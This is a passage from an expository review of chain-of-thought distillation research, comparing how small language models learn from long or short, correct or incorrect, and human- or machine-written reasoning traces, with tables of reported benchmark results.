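A small model can outperform its source here because the filter keeps only the traces that reach a correct answer. But many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. The source model answered 54.1% of the training puzzles correctly, which left 284 traces. If it picked an option at random whenever it lost track, it solved about 31% of the puzzles and guessed another 23% correctly, so roughly two fifths of the 284 traces contained a mistake.

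For another multiple-choice task, Date Understanding, Ho and colleagues checked the surviving traces by hand and found faulty reasoning in 27.6% of them. Removing the faulty traces left 123 of 170 and lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score from 60.4% to 55.0%. Removing 47 traces at random instead lowered it to 50.5%. In such a small set, faulty traces still helped the model, though less than correct ones did.

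GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 63.2% on the five-object version with GPT-4's reasoning in its prompt. That score isn't directly comparable with the small model's 73.3% on three objects, because the puzzles differ in length and number of options. Accuracy per swap is a fairer measure. If a puzzle has as many swaps as objects and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the small model was about 90% accurate per swap and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 91%. Training therefore gave a 6.7-billion-parameter model roughly the reliability that GPT-3.5 Turbo had with written reasoning in its prompt. Without training, the small model was at chance when asked to think step by step.

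However, the trained models may have learned something narrow, because many of the puzzles use the same sentences with different names, so some test puzzles closely resemble training ones. When Ho and colleagues kept whole templates out of the training data for two other tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 60.4% to 49.1% on Date Understanding and from 34.4% to 21.4% on MultiArith. They didn't run this check on the swap puzzle.

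### Long traces and small models

In 2022, the source models wrote a few sentences per problem. It was unclear whether a small model could learn from the much longer traces of reasoning models, with false starts and revisions. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) made two comparisons using the 7,500 training problems of MATH. The first compared traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, with traces from Qwen2.5-32B, which writes short solutions. The second compared traces from a large model, Qwen2.5-72B, with traces from a small one, Qwen2.5-3B. Each comparison used only problems that both source models had solved.

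The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests: MATH, GSM8K, AIME, AMC (an easier American competition) and OlympiadBench.

| Receiving model | Long traces | Short traces | Traces from the 72B model | Traces from the 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
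| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 19.5% | 16.5% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 33.1% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 31.5% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2% | 54.3% | 57.6% | 53.3% |

All five models with up to 3 billion parameters scored higher with short traces, and all five larger models scored higher with long traces. The pattern is weaker for the size of the source model. Only the three smallest models scored higher with traces from the small source model, by 0.8 to 3.5 points, and both 3-billion-parameter models scored slightly higher with traces from the large one.

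Small gaps in this table mean little, because the average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as MATH's 5,000. One more correct answer on AIME raises a model's average by 0.67 points, which is more than the gap between long and short traces for Llama 3.2 3B. The gap for Qwen2.5-1.5B is more reliable, because that model scored 52.3% on MATH with short traces and 41.6% with long ones.

Small models struggle with long traces partly because they learn to reconsider their reasoning without being able to benefit from it. In one example from Li, Yue and colleagues, a small model trained on long traces kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped. Training changed the probabilities of words like "wait" and "but" the most. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialized in mathematics had much less difficulty with long traces, so size alone doesn't explain the problem.

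The amount of detail within a short trace matters too. In *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Chen, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write solutions at six levels of detail. One problem is about a town of 684 people that grows by 25% and then loses 40% of its population. A terse solution multiplies 684 by 1.25 to get 855, then 855 by 0.60 to get 513. A detailed one calculates 25% of 684 (171) and adds it to get 855, then calculates 40% of 855 (342) and subtracts it to get 513.

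On GSM8K, BLOOM with 3 billion parameters, an older and weaker model, rose from 18.2% at the tersest level to 23.8% at the third, then fell to 20.9% at the sixth. Llama 3.2 3B peaked at the fourth level with 63.5%, and Google's Gemma 2B did about equally well at the fifth and sixth, with 53.4% and 53.5%. When Chen and colleagues padded the tersest solutions with filler until they were as long as detailed ones, Gemma 2B's score fell by a point, while real detail raised it by five.

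The results on everyday knowledge also matched those of Ho and colleagues. Gemma 2B scored 69.9% on CommonsenseQA after training on answers and between 66.0% and 68.7% after training on traces, depending on how detailed the traces were.

### The mixed-data remedy

Li, Yue and colleagues proposed mixing the two kinds of trace, with one long trace for every four short ones, or one trace from the large source for every four from the small one. They reasoned that the easy traces keep the training text close to what the small model would write anyway, so that it can learn something from the hard ones. This was the best ratio they tried.

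| Training data for Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | Average of five tests | 
|---|---|---|
| Long traces | 56.2% | 40.3% |
| Short traces | 61.0% | 43.4% |
| One long to four short | 64.7% | 45.9% |
| Large source | 57.5% | 39.7% |
| Small source | 60.3% | 39.4% |
| One large to four small | 65.8% | 45.8% |

The model trained on the first mixture wrote about 1,250 tokens per answer, compared with 3,385 when trained on long traces and 576 when trained on short ones. Llama 3.2 3B gained less, averaging 35.1% with the first mixture and 33.1% with short traces alone.

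Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found a flaw in this comparison. The runs with single-source data updated the model's parameters after every 2 examples on each processor, while the runs with mixed data did so after every 20. Both went through the data twice, so the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates.

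Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with the same grouping of examples for every kind of data and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Traces from the large source alone then did as well as the mixture or better. The researchers didn't rerun the experiments that mixed long and short traces or those with 3-billion-parameter models, so mixing may still help slightly in those cases. But the published gains could come entirely from the gentler training.

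Changing a model less can only be an advantage if the training does harm. Li, Yue and colleagues hadn't reported how the Qwen2.5 models scored before training, so Kajitsuka and colleagues tested this when they repeated the experiments with the published data. They found that training on the traces lowered the scores in most cases. Results from elsewhere fit this. Qwen2.5-7B solved 93.0% of the GSM8K problems by reasoning in words when Jiang and colleagues tested it, and about 86% after Li, Yue and colleagues had trained it on either long or short traces.

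Kajitsuka and colleagues suspect that the new training overwrites skills the model already had (catastrophic forgetting). The small GPT-3 models of 2022 had almost no skill at these tasks to lose, but the Qwen2.5 models had already learned a lot of mathematics, and training on a few thousand solved problems was more likely to disrupt that knowledge than add to it. If so, the table of long and short traces mostly shows which kind of trace did less damage to existing skills.

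### The two five-object puzzles after training

To find cases where traces might help, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose the 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the source models, given a few demonstrations, outscored the receiving models by more than 30 points on average. These included both five-object puzzles. The researchers trained on 150 of each puzzle's 250 questions and tested on the other 100.

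The next table shows scores before and after training. The scores after training are ranges over four source models: Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B-Preview. They come from runs that used only questions that both sources in a pair had solved. The scores before training cover all 250 questions and the scores after training cover only the 100 test questions, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. All models had demonstrations in their prompts.

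| Receiving model | Logical Deduction (5), before | After | Tracking Shuffled Objects (5), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.4% | 28–30% | 15.6% | 77–89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.2% | 42–47% | 18.8% | 94–99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.6% | 54–56% | 39.6% | 97–99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 59–74% | 77.2% | 99–100% |

Fine-tuning on at most 150 traces raised a half-billion-parameter model from guessing to about 80% on the swaps, compared with 63.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4's reasoning in its prompt. The 1.5-billion-parameter model came close to the 99.6% that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached with GPT-4's program.

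Accuracy improved much less on the ordering puzzle. The 7-billion-parameter model scored between 59% and 74%, around GPT-3.5 Turbo's 66.4% with human-written demonstrations and below all four source models, which scored 80% to 92%. In the runs without the restriction on training questions, at least one trained model did worse on this puzzle than before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore count it, along with the seven-object version, among the tasks where training was unreliable.

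Practice probably explains the difference. Each swap requires the same simple update, so 150 worked examples give the model several hundred chances to practice it. The ordering puzzle has no such repeated step.

As in Ho and colleagues' test, the swap puzzles used for testing are of the same type and length as the training puzzles, so the scores don't show how the small models would do with ten swaps or an unfamiliar story. Magister and colleagues' coin-flip model had already lost its advantage with four people instead of two.

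### Choosing the source model

In 2022, Ho and colleagues trained the same small model on reasoning traces from four versions of GPT-3 and concluded that better reasoners make better teachers, because the small model's accuracy rose with its source's. In 2025, Chen and colleagues concluded the opposite after training seven small models on traces from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B and comparing each one's accuracy with its source's across seven datasets. The correlation was 0.25 for BLOOM 3B and between 0.55 and 0.64 for Llama 3.2 and Gemma, so the most accurate source often did not produce the most accurate small model.

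These correlations are a crude measure because they pool datasets of very different difficulty. An easy dataset raises the accuracy of both the source and the small model, which produces a positive correlation even if the choice of source makes no difference. A dataset that is easy for the sources but hard for a small model lowers the correlation. Comparing sources on the same dataset is more relevant.

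Kajitsuka and colleagues made that comparison on their 15 tasks, with each source contributing every trace that ended in a right answer. Averaged over all tasks and the four receiving models, the scores were:

| Pair of source models | Weaker or shorter source | Stronger or longer source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-72B | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview | 67.8% | 69.1% |

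On average, the choice of source made very little difference. With roughly 6,000 test answers per source, the 72-billion-parameter model's half-point lead is smaller than the noise, and QwQ's 1.3-point lead is under two standard errors.

Kajitsuka and colleagues checked individual tasks for the pattern that Li, Yue and colleagues had described, in which the weaker source does better for the smallest models but loses its lead as the models grow. In the first pair, they found it in eight of the eleven tasks where training reliably helped, but in the second pair, which differs in trace length, they found it in only two of ten. With about 100 test questions per task and a single training run, some of these patterns will be due to chance.

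The stronger source had a clear advantage on two tasks, closing a sequence of brackets and sorting words. It solved more of the training questions for these tasks, so it supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many traces. When Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only traces for questions that both sources had solved, the advantage nearly vanished. On the bracket task, the average gap between models trained on traces from the 14- and 72-billion-parameter sources shrank from 18.5 points to 0.25.

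Much of a stronger source's benefit is that it produces more usable traces, which can also explain the 2022 result. The early versions of GPT-3 failed many training questions, so they left the small model with less to learn from. Li, Yue and colleagues deliberately removed this advantage by keeping only problems that both sources had solved. That is the right way to isolate the style of the traces, but in practice people would keep the extra ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend first checking that the trained model beats the untrained one and then, if the candidate sources differ a lot in accuracy, choosing the more accurate source.

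### Matching probabilities as well as words

All of these experiments train on finished text. With access to a source model's internals, training can also use the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token. In *white-box distillation*, the receiving model learns to match those probabilities. Suppose the next word in a trace is Eve's new position, and the source model gives "striker" 90% and "goalkeeper" 8%. Ordinary training on the text uses only the word "striker", while white-box training also uses the 8% probability of "goalkeeper". The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens, where p and q are the two models' probabilities. It is zero when they agree completely.

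In *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models*, Do, Doddipatla and Knill (2025) tested whether reasoning traces add anything to this method. They trained models on 1.44 million examples from a public collection covering about a thousand tasks, once with the reasoning and once without. OpenAI's Codex had written the reasoning, so the source model supplied only probabilities for that text. They then tested the models on 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with three demonstrations in the prompt.

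| Models and test | Before training | Trained without traces | Trained with traces | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B from Qwen-7B, all 27 tasks | 17.8% | 23.1% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Logical Deduction (5) | 11.6% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 36.8% |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 2.8% | 13.6% | 15.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 7B from Llama 2 13B, Logical Deduction (5) | 33.6% | 31.6% | 33.6% | 50.4% |
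| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 15.6% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 21.2% |

For Qwen-1.8B, most of the average gain came from training without traces, and adding traces raised the average by a further 1.3 points. With about 250 questions per task, that is a little under two standard errors. It may also be somewhat inflated, because Do and colleagues ran 20 versions of the model, saved during training, on the test and reported the best score. For Llama 2 7B, training without traces brought no average gain, and training with them raised the average by about 5% of its original value.

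The two puzzles show that little of this was reasoning. Qwen-1.8B's scores rose on both but stayed below the 20% that guessing would give. They most likely rose because the model gave its answer in the required form more often. On the swaps, neither source model did noticeably better than guessing, so there was no skill to transfer.

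## Human-written against machine-written reasoning as training data

Ho and colleagues and Magister and colleagues both trained small models on machine-written traces because human-written ones are expensive, and they discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer. Both choices imply that correct human solutions would be the ideal training data if they were cheap. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea and found that several small models learned more from a stronger model's wrong traces than from correct human solutions.

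Human-written and machine-written reasoning usually differ in authorship, in how complete the steps are, and in whether the reasoning is correct. A difference in scores could come from any of these, so the most useful experiments change one and keep the others fixed.

### Training on traces that end in a wrong answer

Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 write 64 solutions to each training problem. Where possible, they kept one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. They then trained separate copies of each smaller model on the right-answer solutions, the wrong-answer solutions and the human solutions that come with the dataset. All the smaller models were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

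Besides MATH and GSM8K, the experiments used MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, and Countdown. In Countdown, the model must reach a target number using arithmetic on three or four given numbers. For example, 50, 42, 63 and 86 make 57 as (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. Countdown has no human-written solutions. On GSM8K, the 27-billion-parameter model produced a wrong trace for only 594 problems, so each GSM8K training set had 594 examples.

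| Task | Model | Before training | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2 2B | 17% | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | – | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B | 25% | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% | 70% | 69% | 70% |
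| MBPP | Gemma 2 2B | – | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | – | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2 2B | 6% | – | 16% | 36% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | – | 21% | 38% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | – | 18% | 34% |

The scores before training are the better of the zero-shot and four-shot results. The other scores are each model's best test result at any point in training, which inflates all of them.

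The advantage of wrong traces over human solutions is clearest on GSM8K, where it is 11 points for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama. Both gaps are many standard errors wide. The MATH test had only 500 problems, so the Gemma models' 2-point advantage there is within the noise. Five runs with Gemma 2 2B gave nearly the same scores, but all used the same 500 problems. Llama's 4-point advantage on MATH disappears if its scores are averaged, which gives 15% with wrong traces and 17% with human solutions.

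Qwen2.5-1.5B gained nothing on MATH or GSM8K from training on machine-written reasoning, probably because it had already learned a lot of mathematics. But on MBPP it scored 17 points higher when trained on incorrect machine-written programs than on human-written ones.

Some of the gains may come from learning to write out steps or give an answer in the right form, rather than from better reasoning. Llama solved 4% of the GSM8K problems with no demonstrations and 39% with four, so much of its initial trouble must have been with these skills. Incorrect traces can teach both as effectively as correct ones. But on Countdown, where an answer counts only if every operation is right, correct traces beat incorrect ones by 16 to 20 points.

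### What "closer to the model's own text" means

Chandra and colleagues' first explanation is that machine-written text is closer to what the receiving model would write itself. Consider one of their problems, in which 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. Here are two invented solutions:

- A terse human solution: "24/8 = 3."
- A full machine solution: "First find the lemons per gallon: 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75. Then multiply by 4 gallons: 0.75 × 4 = 3. The answer is 3."

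Both solutions are correct, but the 8 in the first appears nowhere in the problem. The writer saw that 4 gallons is an eighth of 32 without writing it down. A small model is likely to give that 8 a low probability and the 32 in the second solution a high one, so the 8 adds much more to the training loss. Training on the terse solution therefore pushes the model strongly to skip a step it can't reliably skip, while training on the full one mostly strengthens steps it can already take.

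When Gemma 2 2B started training on MATH, its average loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the correct machine-written traces, so the machine text was more predictable.

To test the explanation, Chandra and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter model reword the human solutions while keeping their logic and answers. On MATH, training on the reworded solutions raised Gemma 2 2B from 17% to 20% and Gemma 2 9B from 30% to 37%, above the 34% that model reached when trained on correct machine traces. On MBPP, rewording raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 28% to 46% and the other two models by 5 or 6 points.

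However, rewording barely changed how predictable the text was, lowering its *perplexity* only from 3.996 to 3.873. (A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.) The one reworded MATH solution that Chandra and colleagues print ends with the answer in the form the test prompt requests, unlike the human version. If the rest of the data differed in the same way, part of the gain on MATH came from the format. The format can't explain the gains on MBPP, where running the program decides whether it is right.

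*Hint Tuning* (2026) also supports the similarity explanation. Models trained on their own traces did much better than models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 was the stronger model.

### What a wrong trace still teaches

The second explanation is that many steps in a wrong trace are correct. One problem asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin if English and at least one mathematics course are required. There are 3 ways with both mathematics courses, 3 with only algebra and 3 with only geometry, so the answer is 9.

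The 27-billion-parameter model wrote one trace that split the problem into these three cases but miscounted two of them as 6 each and got 15. In another trace, it counted the first case three times and got 9. The filter that Ho and colleagues used would keep the second trace and discard the first, although the first has the better method.

Chandra and colleagues read ten of this model's traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers had faulty reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. The sample is small, but when Ho and colleagues checked traces by hand, they also found many with right answers and faulty reasoning.

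To see how much error the training can absorb, the researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model for completely flawed solutions with invented formulas. In its flawed solution to the lemonade problem, it multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons. They mixed such solutions into the right traces and trained Gemma 2 2B on the mixture:

| Share of completely flawed traces | Accuracy on MATH |
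|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model still matched the 17% it scored with human solutions when a quarter of the traces were flawed. When all of them were flawed, it scored below the 12% it had reached with no training and no demonstrations.

This experiment also shows that the first explanation is incomplete. The flawed traces were about as predictable to the model as the right ones, with a starting loss of 0.59 against 0.57, yet they produced the worst model. Text that resembles the model's own seems to be easier to learn from, but what the model learns depends on whether the steps are right.

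### Solutions by former competitors

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) collected human solutions that were meant to show every thought, unlike those in MATH and GSM8K. Volunteers, all former mathematics competitors, solved 50 competition problems and wrote down their thinking in detail, using about 2,700 tokens per problem. For comparison, the researchers had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview solve the same problems and picked traces of similar length.

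They trained the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 on each set and tested it 64 times on 256 recent competition problems:

| Training data (50 solutions each) | Average accuracy | Accuracy of a vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, fourth version | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| QwQ traces, right answers | 19.3% | 33.6% |
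| QwQ traces, wrong answers | 21.2% | 33.6% |

The base model scored 5.4% without any training when its prompt included 20 QwQ traces as demonstrations, so training on the human solutions did no better than this prompting.

Du and colleagues revised the human solutions three times to make them more like a reasoning model's, but none of the revisions helped. The first revision had marked phases, including a "But wait..." where the solver hits an obstacle. The second added simple special cases. The third put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, whereas people usually write up a solution after finding it and often state a conclusion before the steps that led to it.

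They suspect that the volunteers' varied styles made the data harder to learn from. This fits the finding that results improved when a model edited the solutions, which made them more uniform. But QwQ comes from the same company as the receiving model and has the same number of parameters, so its traces were probably close to what the base model could already write. A fairer test of human writing would include traces from an unrelated reasoning model. With only 50 examples, the training may also have switched on a habit of long reasoning more than it taught mathematics. The QwQ traces did not help the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

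### Author, completeness and correctness

Having a model reword human-written solutions comes closest to changing only the author, because the steps stay the same and the solutions stay correct. Training on the reworded solutions raised accuracy in every case that Chandra and colleagues report. Human authorship itself therefore seems to be a disadvantage for a model learning mathematics or code, though rewording can remove it.

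The effect of correctness is easiest to isolate when the same model writes both the correct and the incorrect traces. Correctness made no difference with QwQ's long traces, a small difference on MATH and a very large one on Countdown. These comparisons understate the importance of correct steps, because a wrong final answer is a poor measure of how wrong a trace is. The mixtures with completely flawed traces are better evidence.

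In Chen and colleagues' test from the previous section, GPT-4o wrote all the solutions, and Gemma 2B learned more from the more detailed ones. A lack of detail can't explain Du and colleagues' result, because their human-written solutions were long and detailed, yet the model learned nothing measurable from them.

### Where people's reasoning helps

The case for human reasoning is stronger in fields where experts know things that models don't. For *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built training data from published medical case reports, in which doctors explain why they ruled out some diagnoses and settled on another. A model extracted the reasons from each report as a list, and the model to be trained then rewrote the list as connected prose, which kept the doctors' content but put it in that model's own wording.

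In one test case, a patient with psychosis had Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body, and had received a liver transplant. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After training, it ruled out three other causes, as the doctors had, and correctly diagnosed schizophrenia.

The table gives accuracy on a single try. Other researchers had already made MedReason-8B by training the same Llama model on machine-written medical reasoning. The outside test has 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, none of them in the training data.

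| Model | 897 case reports, before | After | Outside test, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 27.8% | 7.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 24.9% | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 30.3% | 16.9% | 17.9% |

These gains are real, but Wu and colleagues did not compare them with training on the diagnoses alone, so the doctors' reasoning may not be what helped. Two models in the table started as the same Llama, which allows a rough comparison with machine-written reasoning. The one trained on doctors' reasoning scored 27.8% on the case reports, and the one trained on machine-written reasoning scored 24.8%. Both scored 16.9% on the outside test. With ten tries per case, the gap on the case reports widens to 47.9% against 38.2%, but those test cases come from the same kind of source as the training data.

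*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written and machine-written reasoning on notes from a telephone health service in Alberta. A 77-million-parameter model had to predict which of 12 recommendations a nurse gave, such as home care or an emergency visit. The nurses' reasons are terse lists of guideline criteria, such as an earache with moderate or severe pain, while the machine-written reasons explain in full sentences why the symptoms need attention.

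With Hasan and colleagues' training method, the model scored 50.8 with the nurses' reasons, 50.1 with machine-written reasons and 48.8 without reasons. These are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the 12 recommendations. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs. However, every model had already trained on machine-written reasons in a first stage, which makes the comparison less clear. With an older method that has no such stage, the model scored 49.7 with machine-written reasons and 48.0 with the nurses' reasons.

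### Reasons taken from scientific papers

Scientific papers also contain expert reasoning, usually scattered through the text. For *MUSE*, Cohen and Hope (2026) extracted 32,557 sets from such papers, each made up of a problem, its solution and the reason the solution suits the problem. In one example, the problem is handling searches that need several very different documents. The solution is to represent each document with signals from several parts of a language model, and the reason is that those parts capture different aspects of a text.

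Cohen and Hope trained two 32-billion-parameter models in two ways. One version learned to go straight from the problem to the solution, and the other learned to write the reason first. GPT-5 then rated their solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10:

| Model | Quality rated | Solutions only | Reasons and solutions | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Novelty | 3.09 | 3.80 | 4.21 |
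| | Feasibility | 6.89 | 7.18 | 7.21 |
| | Technical detail | 3.22 | 4.05 | 4.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Novelty | 2.65 | 2.73 | 2.65 |
| | Feasibility | 6.34 | 6.32 | 6.34 |
| | Technical detail | 2.98 | 2.96 | 3.01 |

Qwen3-32B gave the better solution on 63% of the problems when trained with reasons and on 21% when trained without them. But the untrained model scored highest on all three qualities, so the reasons mostly limited the damage from training. The reasons made no difference for the DeepSeek model.

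The reasons are also only partly human text. GPT-4o wrote them from the source paragraphs, and a Claude model later rewrote them to separate each reason from its solution. In an audit, another model judged about 74% of the reasons to be the source authors' own justification. Cohen and Hope didn't train on purely machine-invented reasons, so the experiment can't show whether human or machine reasons make better training data.

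### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Many datasets contain an expert's answer but no reasoning. A common remedy is to show a model the question and the answer and have it write the steps in between, as Magister and colleagues did when they gave PaLM the right answer as a hint. The resulting examples combine a human's answer with machine-written reasoning.

Reasoning can work well as training data when the model being trained writes it. *Weasel* (2026) trains models to operate websites from an expert's recorded actions. Training reasoning models on traces from another source sometimes left them worse than before, so the researchers kept the expert's actions and had each model write its own reasons for them. *ExPO* (2025) found that a model's own explanation of a known answer was more probable under that model than an expert's reasoning. The expert's reasoning pointed more strongly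 to the right answer but was less effective in training.

A model that already knows the answer may justify it without deriving it. In the example of the five books on a shelf, a model that knows the third book is orange could write that the brown book is to its left and the gray book is to its right, so orange must be in the middle. Both clues are real and the answer is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow because the argument never places the white and green books. A small model trained on such text learns to skip steps in a way that works only when the answer is already known.

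Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured this dependence on the answer in three ways:

- How many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the trace.
- How much more certain the model is of each next token when it can see the answer. If its uncertainty at a given point is 2 bits without the answer and 1.5 with it, the answer contributed 0.5 bits there.
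- How much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the trace.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end made the answer slightly less visible in the text, but the answer influenced the writing more. On the researchers' normalized scales, the first measure fell from 41.9 to 40.2 and the second rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of a white bear, though the measurements don't establish that anything similar happens inside a model.

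In their own method, the model first outlines the types of steps, such as planning, inference and checking, with descriptions like "calculate the ratio" that leave out the values. It then writes the full trace from the outline. All three measures fell, to 30.3, 33.3 and 40.8. In another version, they trained a separate model to write traces this way.

They trained Qwen3 models on 100,000 backwards traces for ordinary chat questions and tested them on subjects that the data hardly covered:

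| Training data | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 58.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| Plain backwards traces | 33.3% | 49.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Told to hide the answer | 35.0% | 51.0% | 52.5% | 60.1% |
| Outline first | 40.0% | 53.2% | 56.7% | 62.7% |
| Outline first, trained writer | 44.2% | 56.6% | 59.2% | 65.2% |

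Peng and colleagues attribute the fall from 70.0% to 33.3% partly to traces that teach a confident style without exploration. They also acknowledge that the training data had little competition-level mathematics. Even the best traces left the small model 26 points below where it started. The share of the fall due to writing the traces backwards is unknown, because there is no version trained on ordinary forward traces for the same questions and tested on AIME.

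They did make that comparison on open-ended user requests, using a smaller set of 16,000 questions. Training on forward traces gave a score of 45.2, and training on plain backwards traces gave 44.0. Writing the backwards traces from an outline raised the score to 48.2.
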